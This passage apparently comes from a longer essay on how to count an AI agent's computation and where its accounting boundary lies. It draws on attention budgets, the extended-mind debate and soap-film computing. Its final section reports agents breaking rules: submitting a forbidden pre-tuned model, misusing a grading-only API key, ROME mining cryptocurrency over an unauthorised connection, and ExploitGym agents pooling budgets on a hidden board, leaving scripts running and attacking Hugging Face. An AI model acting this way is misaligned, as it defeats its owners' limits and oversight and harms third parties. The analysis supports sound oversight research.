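Wages and hours are simpler units, but they give very different results. The $4 in the timetable example would buy 400,000 tokens. If it buys ten minutes of a person's time, the central estimate for that time is 3 million tokens, and if it buys two hours, 36 million. The base pay in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments ranged from £12 an hour for ordinary online workers to £140 for the fundraisers, so counting by wages makes an hour of a fundraiser's work equal to almost twelve hours of an online worker's, rather than one. Wages are the right unit for a bill, but hours are a better measure of human effort, although reported hours aren't always exact. TaskRabbit recorded an hour for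 a job that took 16 minutes from the worker's first message to the last step.

### A separate budget for attention

If hours don't convert sensibly into tokens or dollars, an owner can give them a limit of their own. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes this for companies whose agents write software. Each task would have a budget for money and computation, one for risk, and one for human attention, which covers answering the agent's questions, reviewing and approving its work, and dealing with its mistakes. The company would choose the plan with the highest value of

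E[V] − λC − μE[L] − νH

where V is the value of the finished work, C its cost in money and computation, L the loss if it fails, and H the human attention it needs. The company sets λ, μ and ν according to how much it cares about each.

Suppose a good timetable is worth $200 to the school, the expected loss from mistakes is $10, and λ and μ are both 1. The agent can send rough drafts to the deputy head, which costs $1 in tokens and takes three hours of reviewing. Or it can check its drafts more carefully first, which costs $4 in tokens and takes one hour of reviewing.

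| Plan | Score if attention is free (ν = 0) | Score at $30 per hour (ν = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Send rough drafts | 200 − 1 − 10 = 189 | 189 − 90 = 99 |
| Check first | 200 − 4 − 10 = 186 | 186 − 30 = 156 |

If the deputy head's attention is not counted, the agent does better by using two more hours of it to save $3 in tokens. The direction and payment tests would not count this time, because the agent neither instructs nor pays its supervisor. An attention budget covers it without treating the supervisor as the agent's helper.

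Unlike a token budget, an attention budget can give an agent that has little left a reason to avoid asking for human review, which is often there to catch mistakes. Bhati warns that using little attention on checks can be a bad sign if it results from skipped tests or careless approvals. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a related effect in an economic model where people check only the last in a chain of steps done by AI. Joining four steps into one chain cuts the number of checks from four to one, which saves attention, but an error in the first step could then spread through the other three before anyone looks. One remedy would be to set aside hours for required reviews and not let the agent save them or use them for anything else. Bhati's proposal draws on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own, so it is still unclear how agents would behave under such a budget.

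### Evidence that would favour one test

The but-for test would be more practical if researchers could reliably estimate what people would do without an agent. Hackenburg and colleagues could do so because they had a control group. A group of schools could run a similar trial by giving half of them an agent's draft and the other half a deputy head's draft, then counting the swaps in each half. If the difference were about the same each year, a school could attribute an average number of extra swaps to its agent. It still couldn't tell whether the agent caused a particular swap.

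The main question about the direction test is whether agents get most of their human help by giving instructions. Researchers could give agents the same task with and without a limit on directed work, and record all the hours that people spent on it. If the limit reduced the total, the test would be working. If directed hours fell but people spent that time answering questions and repairing drafts instead, the agents would only have shifted the work to forms of help that the test doesn't count.

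The payment test would gain support if unpaid help were rare and pay roughly followed hours worked. The cases so far suggest otherwise, but there are few of them. The marketplace studies can't resolve this because they mostly describe what posters asked for. Of the 779 task listings YeckehZaare examined, 404 had already been cancelled. To compare the tests on real jobs, researchers would need the agents' messages and a record of how long each person worked.

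## When the surroundings do the computing

Besides getting help from models, programs and people, an agent can arrange objects so that they keep pushing the world toward its goal. This makes it harder to say where the agent's computation ends, because we can describe almost any physical change as a kind of computing. If there is a fact about where it ends, the accounting boundary should follow it, and otherwise whoever sets the budget has to choose the boundary.

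### A thermostat and a hundred doors

Arbital gives the example of an AI that builds a thermostat. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target, switches the heating on or off, and keeps doing so after the AI has finished. If it checks once a minute, it makes 525,600 comparisons a year. The thermostat is far from being a subagent, but it keeps part of the world in a chosen state, so a rule that covered only subagents would not cover it.

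Arbital suggests that a satisficer reliably stays mild only if all its reasoning follows fixed satisficing methods and it builds nothing in its surroundings that computes more than a pocket calculator does. That limit would allow a thermostat. But it doesn't limit how many devices the AI builds, and a computer's processor consists of billions of switches that are each far simpler than a calculator. So we would also need a rule for when many small devices count as one large one.

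Stuart Armstrong, who described the subagent problem, looked for a measure that would tell a subagent from a mere tool. In Armstrong's example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others forever. The AI will soon be asleep and can only program a simple robot to open a door. A few seconds after it falls asleep, somebody will announce the right door. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and a robot that processes the announcement succeeds every time. The difference is a factor of 100, or

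log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

of selection. The AI could not have supplied these bits itself, however long it thought, because it was asleep before the announcement. Armstrong hoped to build a scale from such differences. A robot with one fixed action would be at the bottom, and a robot that the AI had moved into and fully controlled would be at the top.

Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to stop the robot. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a cannon has to aim. A robot with neither has to bargain with the guard or trick them, which takes far more processing. The most destructive robot therefore gets the lowest score on this scale. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea, because the AI could again build something that falls just outside the definition.

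The number of bits doesn't separate tools from subagents well either. Suppose the unheated room is equally likely to be at any temperature within a 20-degree range, and the thermostat keeps it within a one-degree range. That is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If each day's weather is independent of the last, the thermostat's total for a year is almost 1,600 bits, more than 200 times the robot's. And if the floor happened to slope toward the right door, a ball would roll there every time and get the same 6.6 bits as the robot that listened. As with the good timetable, we can't tell from the number of bits what produced the result.

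### Tetris players who turn pieces to think

People also use their surroundings to save themselves thought. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) measured this in players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes made of four squares to fill complete rows. Players turned every type of piece more often than necessary. A piece with four distinct orientations, for example, would need 1.5 turns on average if players first decided where it should go and then pressed only the necessary keys.

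Players seem to do this because turning a piece on the screen is faster than imagining it turned. A quarter turn on the screen took as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the key. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head, so using the key saves about 500 to 900 milliseconds. The estimate for mental turning is rough because it comes from a pilot test with three players.

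They found two more habits of this kind. A new piece comes into view gradually, and turning it early reveals its full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn it early when neither the visible part nor its column showed which piece was coming. In about 1% of drops, players first moved the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Players did this mainly before long drops, where a misjudged column is more likely. The average drop was 13 to 16 squares, but it was 19 or 20 when players had first moved the piece to the wall.

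Kirsh and Maglio call these epistemic actions, physical actions that mainly reduce the memory, steps or errors involved in thinking. Pragmatic actions bring the player closer to the goal. A single key press can do both, so it is often hard to prove why the player made it. The trip to the wall is the clearest example of an epistemic action because it moves the piece away from where the player wants it.

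A computation budget that counted only a player's thinking would show less use each time the player turned a piece on the screen instead of mentally, even though the game's processor was doing that work. Any player can shift work this way without hiring a helper or starting a program.

### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the Tetris study to argue that some of this outside work is part of the player's thinking. They compare three ways of judging whether a shape fits a gap: rotating it in the head, rotating it with a button, and rotating it with a future brain implant that works as fast as the button. The implant seems on a par with ordinary imagination. The button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that if we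 would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also do so when it happens elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. In their view, the notebook counts as part of Otto's memory because he always has it, can easily use it, automatically trusts it, and has consciously accepted what is in it. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would probably not count.

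In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, so that a person can do it anywhere. They reply that what matters is reliable access, and an engineer who always carries a slide rule has reliable access to it. The brain isn't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

Many agents keep a file of notes that they read at the start of every session, and such a file meets Otto's conditions well. Last year's timetable, which the school's agent reads once, is more like the guidebook. If the agent checks the solver's schedule before using it, it doesn't automatically trust the solver, so the solver is less clearly part of the agent than if the agent had accepted the schedule unchecked. That may be reasonable in a theory of belief, but as an accounting rule it would count less of the solver's 384 core-hours toward a careful agent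 than toward a careless one.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A muscle's nerves control its contraction, for example, but they aren't part of the muscle.

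In their view, a process counts as thinking because of its own nature, so there must be a "mark of the cognitive" that distinguishes thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from tools such as DVD players. But they admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

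Clark replied that not every part of a thinking process needs content of this kind. For example, someone may solve a problem by picturing overlapping circles, where the overlap gets its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answered that the convention explains how the person came to have such an image, but not what gives the image its meaning now.

Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, accepts that defenders of the extended mind infer constitution from coupling, but denies that this is a fallacy. Nerves aren't part of muscles, but both are parts of a neuromuscular system, and we identify such a system by looking at what is coupled to what. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that there is a fallacy but don't think tight coupling is enough. They hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system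 as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean.

I think we can set a budget without settling this debate. The solver ran for 384 core-hours whether or not we call that thinking, and a mark of the cognitive would be hard to apply to an agent whose written reasoning consists entirely of words, which have their meaning by convention. But the objection about coupling still applies, because the agent also depends on a power station, and nobody would count the station's control computers as part of the agent's resources. Piredda's reply applies too, since we can measure the agent alone or with its solver, as long as we say which.

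### Reading chess moves from a waterfall

A wide boundary faces an even more basic problem if everything in the surroundings computes. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall carries out any computation we like. Suppose the laws of physics turn three of its possible starting states, A, B and C, into the final states X, Y and Z. If we label A, B and C with three chess positions, and X, Y and Z with the best move in each, the waterfall turns positions into good moves. With other labels, it would factor numbers. John Searle and others concluded that what a computation is about depends on an outside observer. If an observer's labels were enough to make something a computation, an agent near a river would have an unlimited amount of outside computation to account for.

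Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers by asking how somebody would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state and to read a good move from the final state. Any such method would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, just as we can't label X, Y and Z in the example without already knowing the best moves. Aaronson therefore conjectures, though nobody has proved it, that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs about as much time and memory.

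The test must also require that the translation into and out of the waterfall be too weak to solve the problem alone. Otherwise, an agent could work out a chess move itself, throw a stone into the waterfall and announce the move, and the waterfall would count as part of a successful procedure. Complexity theorists use the same safeguard when they compare problems that a computer can solve efficiently. They often limit the translation to working memory that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is some small multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to keep track of a place in the input but not to store the whole input.

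We can turn Aaronson's question into a rough measure of help:

help = agent's own work without the object − agent's own work with it

The second term includes the work of translating the problem and reading the answer. The solver's row in the table assumes that the agent would need 2 million tokens to find a timetable by itself.

| Object | Own work without it | Own work with it | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
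| Waterfall, for chess | The whole calculation | The whole calculation, plus the labelling | None |
| Turning key in Tetris | 800 to 1,200 milliseconds | About 300 milliseconds | 500 to 900 milliseconds |
| Solver, for the timetable | 2 million tokens | 500 tokens | Almost 2 million tokens |
| Thermostat, for a year | 525,600 comparisons | None, once it is built | 525,600 comparisons |

This measure distinguishes objects that help the agent compute from those that don't, such as waterfalls, without relying on anyone's labels. But it measures the work the agent saved, which can differ greatly from the work the object did. It also doesn't show whose total the work should count toward, since a public thermometer saves work for everyone who reads it.

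### Soap films and hard problems

Some natural processes seem to pass Aaronson's test. The Steiner tree problem is to connect several points on a flat surface with the shortest possible network of lines, adding junctions wherever they help. It is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, point out that if we put pegs between two glass plates, dip them in soapy water and take them out, a soap film will connect the pegs. Placing the pegs takes a number of steps proportional to how many there are, and the dipping takes two more. If the film always formed the shortest network, it would solve hard problems in very few steps, and an agent that could use it would have a powerful outside resource.

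A soap film shrinks only until no small change would make it shorter. With four pegs at the corners of a rectangle measuring 12 by 10 centimetres, there are two networks at which it can stop. Each has two junctions joined by a middle line. If that line runs parallel to the long sides, the total length is

12 + 10√3 ≈ 29.3 centimetres

and if it runs parallel to the short sides, the total is

10 + 12√3 ≈ 30.8 centimetres

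The second network is 5% too long. To change into the first, the film would have to pass through a cross whose four arms meet at one point. The cross has a total length of 31.2 centimetres, so the film would have to grow before it could shrink. The number of such traps can rise quickly with more pegs.

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson reports testing soap films with two glass plates, copper rods and a plastic tub. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs, up to seven, it failed to do so more often. Dipping the same arrangement again could produce a different network, and some films didn't connect all the pegs. Films sometimes started out too long and slowly shortened, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs. These were informal trials by one person, but they agree with the calculation. A film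 can give a fair first guess, which the agent then has to check and perhaps improve.

So leaving soap films and rivers out of a budget probably omits very little. Nearly all the outside computation worth counting comes from people and from machines built to compute. The hard cases in between are ordinary objects that an agent has set up to respond to events, such as the thermostat.

### Agency depends on a frame

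Even when we know what computes, we still have to decide whose computation it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that we can't decide whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Whether a system has each of these properties depends on a further choice, which a thermostat can illustrate.

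| Property | What we have to choose | Two ways to describe the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What is inside the system | The dial and sensor, or these plus the heater |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | The thermostat turns on the heat, or the person who set the dial does |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | It aims for 20 degrees, or it only obeys physics |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | It responds to the cold, or it follows one fixed rule |

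Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, in a learning system that uses a neural network, we can treat the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers as part of the world it observes. Where we draw the boundary can change important properties of the problem, including which behaviour is best.

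Goals are the hardest of the four to define. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour. We need an extra principle to exclude such descriptions, for example that calling something an agent should help us predict what it does.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no proof and no formal definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose one. They also call the choices arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. Several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good for every purpose, as the example of the stick shows.

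The argument has only a limited effect on budgeting. Two people who disagree about whether the solver is part of the agent can still agree that it ran for 384 core-hours on the school's machines, and differ only on which account to put those hours in.

### Limits on a boundary somebody chose

A limit can work even if the quantity it restricts depends on a convention. A car's speed, for example, depends on what we measure it against. A parked car travels at about 107,000 kilometres an hour relative to the Sun. Police can still enforce a limit of 50 because everyone measures speed against the road. This convention works because it was fixed in advance and drivers can't change it.

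An agent can't change its accounting boundary either, if its owner fixes the boundary before the task begins. But unlike a driver, an agent can move work across the boundary, so the owner also has to watch what crosses it.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure one kind of outside help once the boundary is fixed. The researchers put the boundary around an agent's parameters, or weights, and measure how much memory the surroundings replace. The agent learns to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, either with a visible path marking the shortest route or with no path as a control. An agent with 16 weights per action and a visible path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. By the researchers' definition, the path replaced at most 64 − 16 = 48 weights per action.

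That figure depends on which two agents we compare. Without the path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal, so matching the small agent's success might take 240 extra weights instead of 48. Still, we can use the experiment to measure outside help, which philosophers have debated only as a yes-or-no question.

Martin and colleagues also proved a simple theorem about such marks. If something an agent sees now guarantees that it saw a particular different thing earlier, the agent can drop at least one observation from its record and predict the next one just as well. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that the page was once unfolded and that somebody has been there, and so has one less thing to remember.

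In another version of the experiment, the agent left a fading trail wherever it went. In at least one case, this trail also let an agent do as well as one with more weights and no trail. Nobody rewarded the agents for leaving or following trails. A rule that counts only the help an agent deliberately arranged would leave out the trail, because the agent learned in a place where its own tracks were visible.

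The school could do the equivalent by running its agent on the same timetable with and without the solver and comparing how many tokens it uses. This works only for things the school can remove, and the school has to decide what the agent keeps in the control run. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about people. Anyone asking what the unaided human mind can compute has to decide whether to allow pencil and paper and, if so, why not a computer. An agent without its solver might write a new one, and an agent that also lacks a command line might work through the timetable in its notes, so the measured value of the solver's help depends on what the control run allows.

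A control run can't settle how to treat devices that keep running after the task ends. The thermostat adds nothing to the agent's computation if we count only the agent's own program, but if we count everything the agent has switched on, it adds 525,600 comparisons a year even after the agent stops. Both counts are correct, so an owner who wants nothing left running has to say so in the rules before the agent starts and list what must be off at the end.

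## What budgeted agents have done with outside resources

The choice of accounting boundary matters in practice largely because agents sometimes use resources their owners did not give them. Researchers have recorded several such cases, and in some of them the agent never exceeded the limit its owner had set.

### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor for AI work, to improve a small base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions well. Each of the 28 tasks paired one of four base models with one of seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The agents could use the internet freely and choose their own data and methods. The rules forbade them to train on the test questions, change the scoring program, or train or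 submit any model other than the one supplied.

The limit covers the processor on which an agent runs its experiments, but not the agent's own thinking, which happens on its provider's machines. When GPT-5.3 Codex ran at high reasoning effort instead of medium, its average token use rose from 10.6 million to 29.1 million per run, and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. Both settings had the same ten-hour limit, which didn't count the extra tokens.

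The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. The developers' own tuned versions of the models scored 51.1%, but agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%.

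The developers' versions are free to download, so an agent could roughly double its score by submitting one. According to Rank and colleagues, this kind of tuning takes thousands of processor-hours. If it took 2,000, the submitted version would have been tuned with 200 times the computation that the agent's budget allows.

The judges found one agent, Kimi K2.5, that submitted the developer's tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts at training. It wrote in a script comment that all its attempts had produced garbage. In an earlier round with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded a tuned model, which is one reason the researchers tightened the rules and added an AI judge to look for cheating. In another run, Claude noticed that the tuned version did well, reread its instructions, and went back to the base model.

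A count of the agent's own tokens would show only the few it took to fetch and submit the file. Charging for delegated work would add nothing, because the developer had finished the tuning before the agent started. A count of everything behind the result would include the tuning, but the number might be hard to notice. Suppose the base model has 1.7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter and token, that took about 10²³ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 2,000 hours of tuning adds

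2,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 3%. The agent's own ten hours would have added a little over 0.01%. To make the substitution stand out, the count would have to start from the base model that the researchers supplied.

### A borrowed key

Some of the tests need an OpenAI model to grade the answers, so Rank and colleagues gave the agents a key to OpenAI's paid service and told them to use it only for grading. In one run, an agent used it for something else. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rule forbade using the key to make training data. It then spent hours on training runs that produced garbled text. At about the seventh hour, it considered generating 200 to 500 examples of creative writing, and it ran a script that called another OpenAI model. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still read.

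The agent had about three hours of its budget left. Most agents in the study stopped early, and some typically finished within two or three hours. When the researchers tried a 20-hour limit, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. A larger budget might therefore have done little to prevent either violation.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own questions and answers about health and trained the small model on them, which the rules allowed. Both agents used a large model's output to teach a small one, and the processor limit doesn't cover the work of producing that output. A rule that counts delegated work against the budget would at least include the other model's tokens in the first run, and a count of the agent's own tokens would include the questions and answers it wrote in the second.

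*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case. In an informal run, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested its software on models outside the set the researchers had allowed.

These cases are rare compared with a simpler kind of cheating, using test material in training. The AI judge in Rank and colleagues' study raised 23 flags for this across five agents, including 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. The judge can miss cases and raise false flags, so the true numbers may differ. But the comparison suggests that agents under pressure to score well misuse resources already available to them more often than they bring in outside computation.

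### Processors put to another use

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. The agent worked in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the rest of the network.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular times, the team compared them with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer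 and used processors assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

The team doesn't report how much computation the agent diverted, whether the mining earned anything, or what the agent was trying to achieve. They describe the events as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether the mining served any goal. The idea of a motive comes mainly from the press. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle" and added that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy. The paper gives no evidence that ROME wanted or spent money, though the general point about cryptocurrency may be true.

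A meter that measures only quantity would miss such a diversion. Suppose a training job has eight processors for ten hours, or 80 processor-hours. If the agent uses two of them for mining, the meter still shows 80, although the training gets only 60. Six processors need 13 hours and 20 minutes to do the same work, so the owner might notice that training is slow, but slow training has many causes.

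Even the widest ledger would omit the mining, which had no bearing on the agent's answers and so doesn't belong in their causal graph. A rule for delegated work would count the mining program if the owner metered every program the agent started, but it would record only more processor time, without showing that the time went to a different purpose.

The mining was detected through one of its effects, the unusual traffic it sent through the firewall. A firewall is a very crude measure of impact, and it would not have caught a diversion that stayed on the local machines. To detect a change of purpose reliably, an owner has to know which programs are running and what they are for.

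### From computation to money

Cryptocurrency mining also weakens the separation between budgets. In mining, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays the winner in new coins. Whoever controls a processor can therefore turn computation into coins, sell them, and use the money to hire a person or rent another processor.

Suppose an agent has the use of 100 processors and a separate spending limit of $5. If each processor earns 5 cents an hour from mining, a day's work brings in

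100 × 24 × $0.05 = $120

which would pay 30 people $4 each to work on a timetable. At the $2.50 an hour that Rank and colleagues give as the lower price for renting an H100, the same day costs the owner $6,000. Nobody would choose to raise $120 this way with their own money, but the agent's spending limit doesn't include the $6,000.

Separate limits on computation and money work inside a simulation, where the agent can't trade one for the other. Outside a simulation, the agent can buy computation or sell it for money. The owner then has to limit what the agent spends from any source, including money it raises by persuasion, and which jobs its assigned processors may run.

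### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

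OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models.

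Each agent had its own budget. The budgets varied, and some were large enough for an agent to run for several days. OpenAI removed the exact sizes from the published report, but it does describe how the agents used the differences between their budgets.

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research. The newer agent later coordinated hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newer agent's assignments.

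Some of the experiments the group wanted were likely to crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of finishing its task. The coordinating agent often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer for these experiments. Several volunteers ended their own runs by doing so, while sending the others useful information. Some left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agent had stopped.

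Some agents were less willing than others. One with a very large remaining budget wrote that stopping early would help the team but might forfeit its own chance, and it agreed only after others pressed it. Another prepared an experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

Many volunteers probably gave up more than they realised. They thought they had little to lose because they believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for having seen an answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have received full marks by handing in the answer.

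Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period they studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Their evidence is limited because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Still, regardless of how well it is organised, a group can learn what the scorer does after one member submits its work and use that knowledge for the other members. A lone agent can never learn this because it stops when it submits.

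### Why separate limits don't bound a group

The real budgets are secret, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 700 agents have a million tokens each, and a project needs 20 million. No agent can complete it alone, but if each gives 3% of its allowance, the group has 21 million tokens for the project and every agent stays within its own limit.

The owner's total bill is no higher than planned, because the owner had already agreed to 700 million tokens. What fails is the limit on any single piece of work. If the agents' limits are b₁ to bₙ, the owner expects no project to use more than the largest of them, but a group that cooperates can spend up to

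b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

on one project. Sharing the result stretches the pool further. If all 700 agents needed the same finding and each had to produce it separately, they would need 14 billion tokens. With a message board, 20 million are enough.

A conserved budget would end a runaway loop, but it doesn't prevent one agent from using another's allowance. The owner had given each agent its allowance directly, and messages on the board didn't transfer tokens, so an agent could use only the tokens needed to write one line and assign another agent a day's work.

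Pooling also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing its own task, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chance of success for each of m other agents by δ. The expected number of completed tasks goes up if

m × δ > p

With 699 other agents each gaining 0.0001, the left side is about 0.07. The experiment is worthwhile for the group if the volunteer's own chance is 1%, but not if it is 50%. For an isolated agent, m is 0 and the experiment is never worthwhile. This is why recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets, and why some agents were easier to persuade when they believed they were already disqualified.

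The owner could set a limit for the whole group on each project, but somebody would have to work out which agents were on which project. Under the direction test, the main coordinator's total would have far exceeded its own use, but reconstructing who assigned what is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of model time to trace who had written, read and acted on the messages.

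It is easier to keep the agents apart from the start, since separate budgets only work as separate limits if the agents can't exchange work. The budgets didn't end the attack either. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Whether unclear instructions explain the shortcuts

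A less worrying explanation for some of these cases is that nobody had told the agents clearly enough what was off limits. An agent told to get the highest score might reasonably take this to mean by any available method. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility and reports some evidence for it.

A preliminary experiment compared runs of the PostTrainBench task with and without the four rules against specific kinds of cheating. Agents cheated in 4 of 5 runs without the rules and in none of 4 runs with them. If the rules made no difference, all four cases of cheating would fall in the group without rules about 4% of the time. But the runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, so the rules may not be the only cause. In a second experiment without the rules, agents cheated in 2 of 3 runs, and in none of 3 when asked to keep a log of their attempts.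 A difference that large would arise by chance one time in five.

The main study gives less support to this reading. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents prediction tasks, two of which contained an optional shortcut. For example, records from the same person or device might appear in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up the usual value instead of predicting it. This improves the public score but fails on new people. A third task had no pattern to find, so any real gain came from fitting the public answers. On average, two AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as cheating.

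Half the runs included an explicit warning against such shortcuts. The warning reduced the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, which suggests that unclear instructions were not the main cause. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Six of the seven agents also showed that they had recognised the shortcut in at least 88% of their cheating runs. Asking agents to judge the validity of each attempt as they logged it made almost no difference. They cheated in 40 of 71 runs with the request and 35 of 63 without it.

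These shortcuts were in the data, so the study doesn't measure how often agents use outside computation. However, its results make the other cases harder to explain by unclear wording alone. Kimi K2.5 had an explicit rule against submitting a finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had restated the rule about the key before breaking it, so forgetting is a better explanation than misunderstanding. In the OpenAI incident, agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and continued anyway.

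But poor task design contributed to that incident. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and the agents that looked hardest for other solutions had usually been given one of these tasks. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have mistaken messages on the board for legitimate instructions. The evidence on ROME is inconclusive, because the team reports that no prompt asked for mining but doesn't say whether any prompt forbade it.

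### The cases on four ledgers

| Case | Agent's own computation | Delegated work | Everything behind the result | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 submits a finished model | A few tokens to fetch and submit it | Nothing, as the tuning was already done | The tuning, though it is small next to the base model's training | Almost nothing |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max uses the key to make training data | The text of its script | The second model's tokens | Those tokens and the second model's training | A small charge to the key's owner |
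| ROME mines cryptocurrency | The usual processor-hours, with no sign of a new purpose | The mining program's time, if the owner meters each program | Nothing, as the mining didn't affect the answers | Unusual traffic, higher costs and slower training |
| OpenAI's agents pool their work | Each agent's tokens, all within its own limit | Work done on another agent's instructions, if someone can trace it | Every shared finding that an agent used | The attack on Hugging Face |

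No column covers every case well. The effects column captures the two most harmful cases but barely captures the two in PostTrainBench, where the harm was mainly to the fairness of a comparison. The count of everything behind the result captures the finished model but barely captures the mining.

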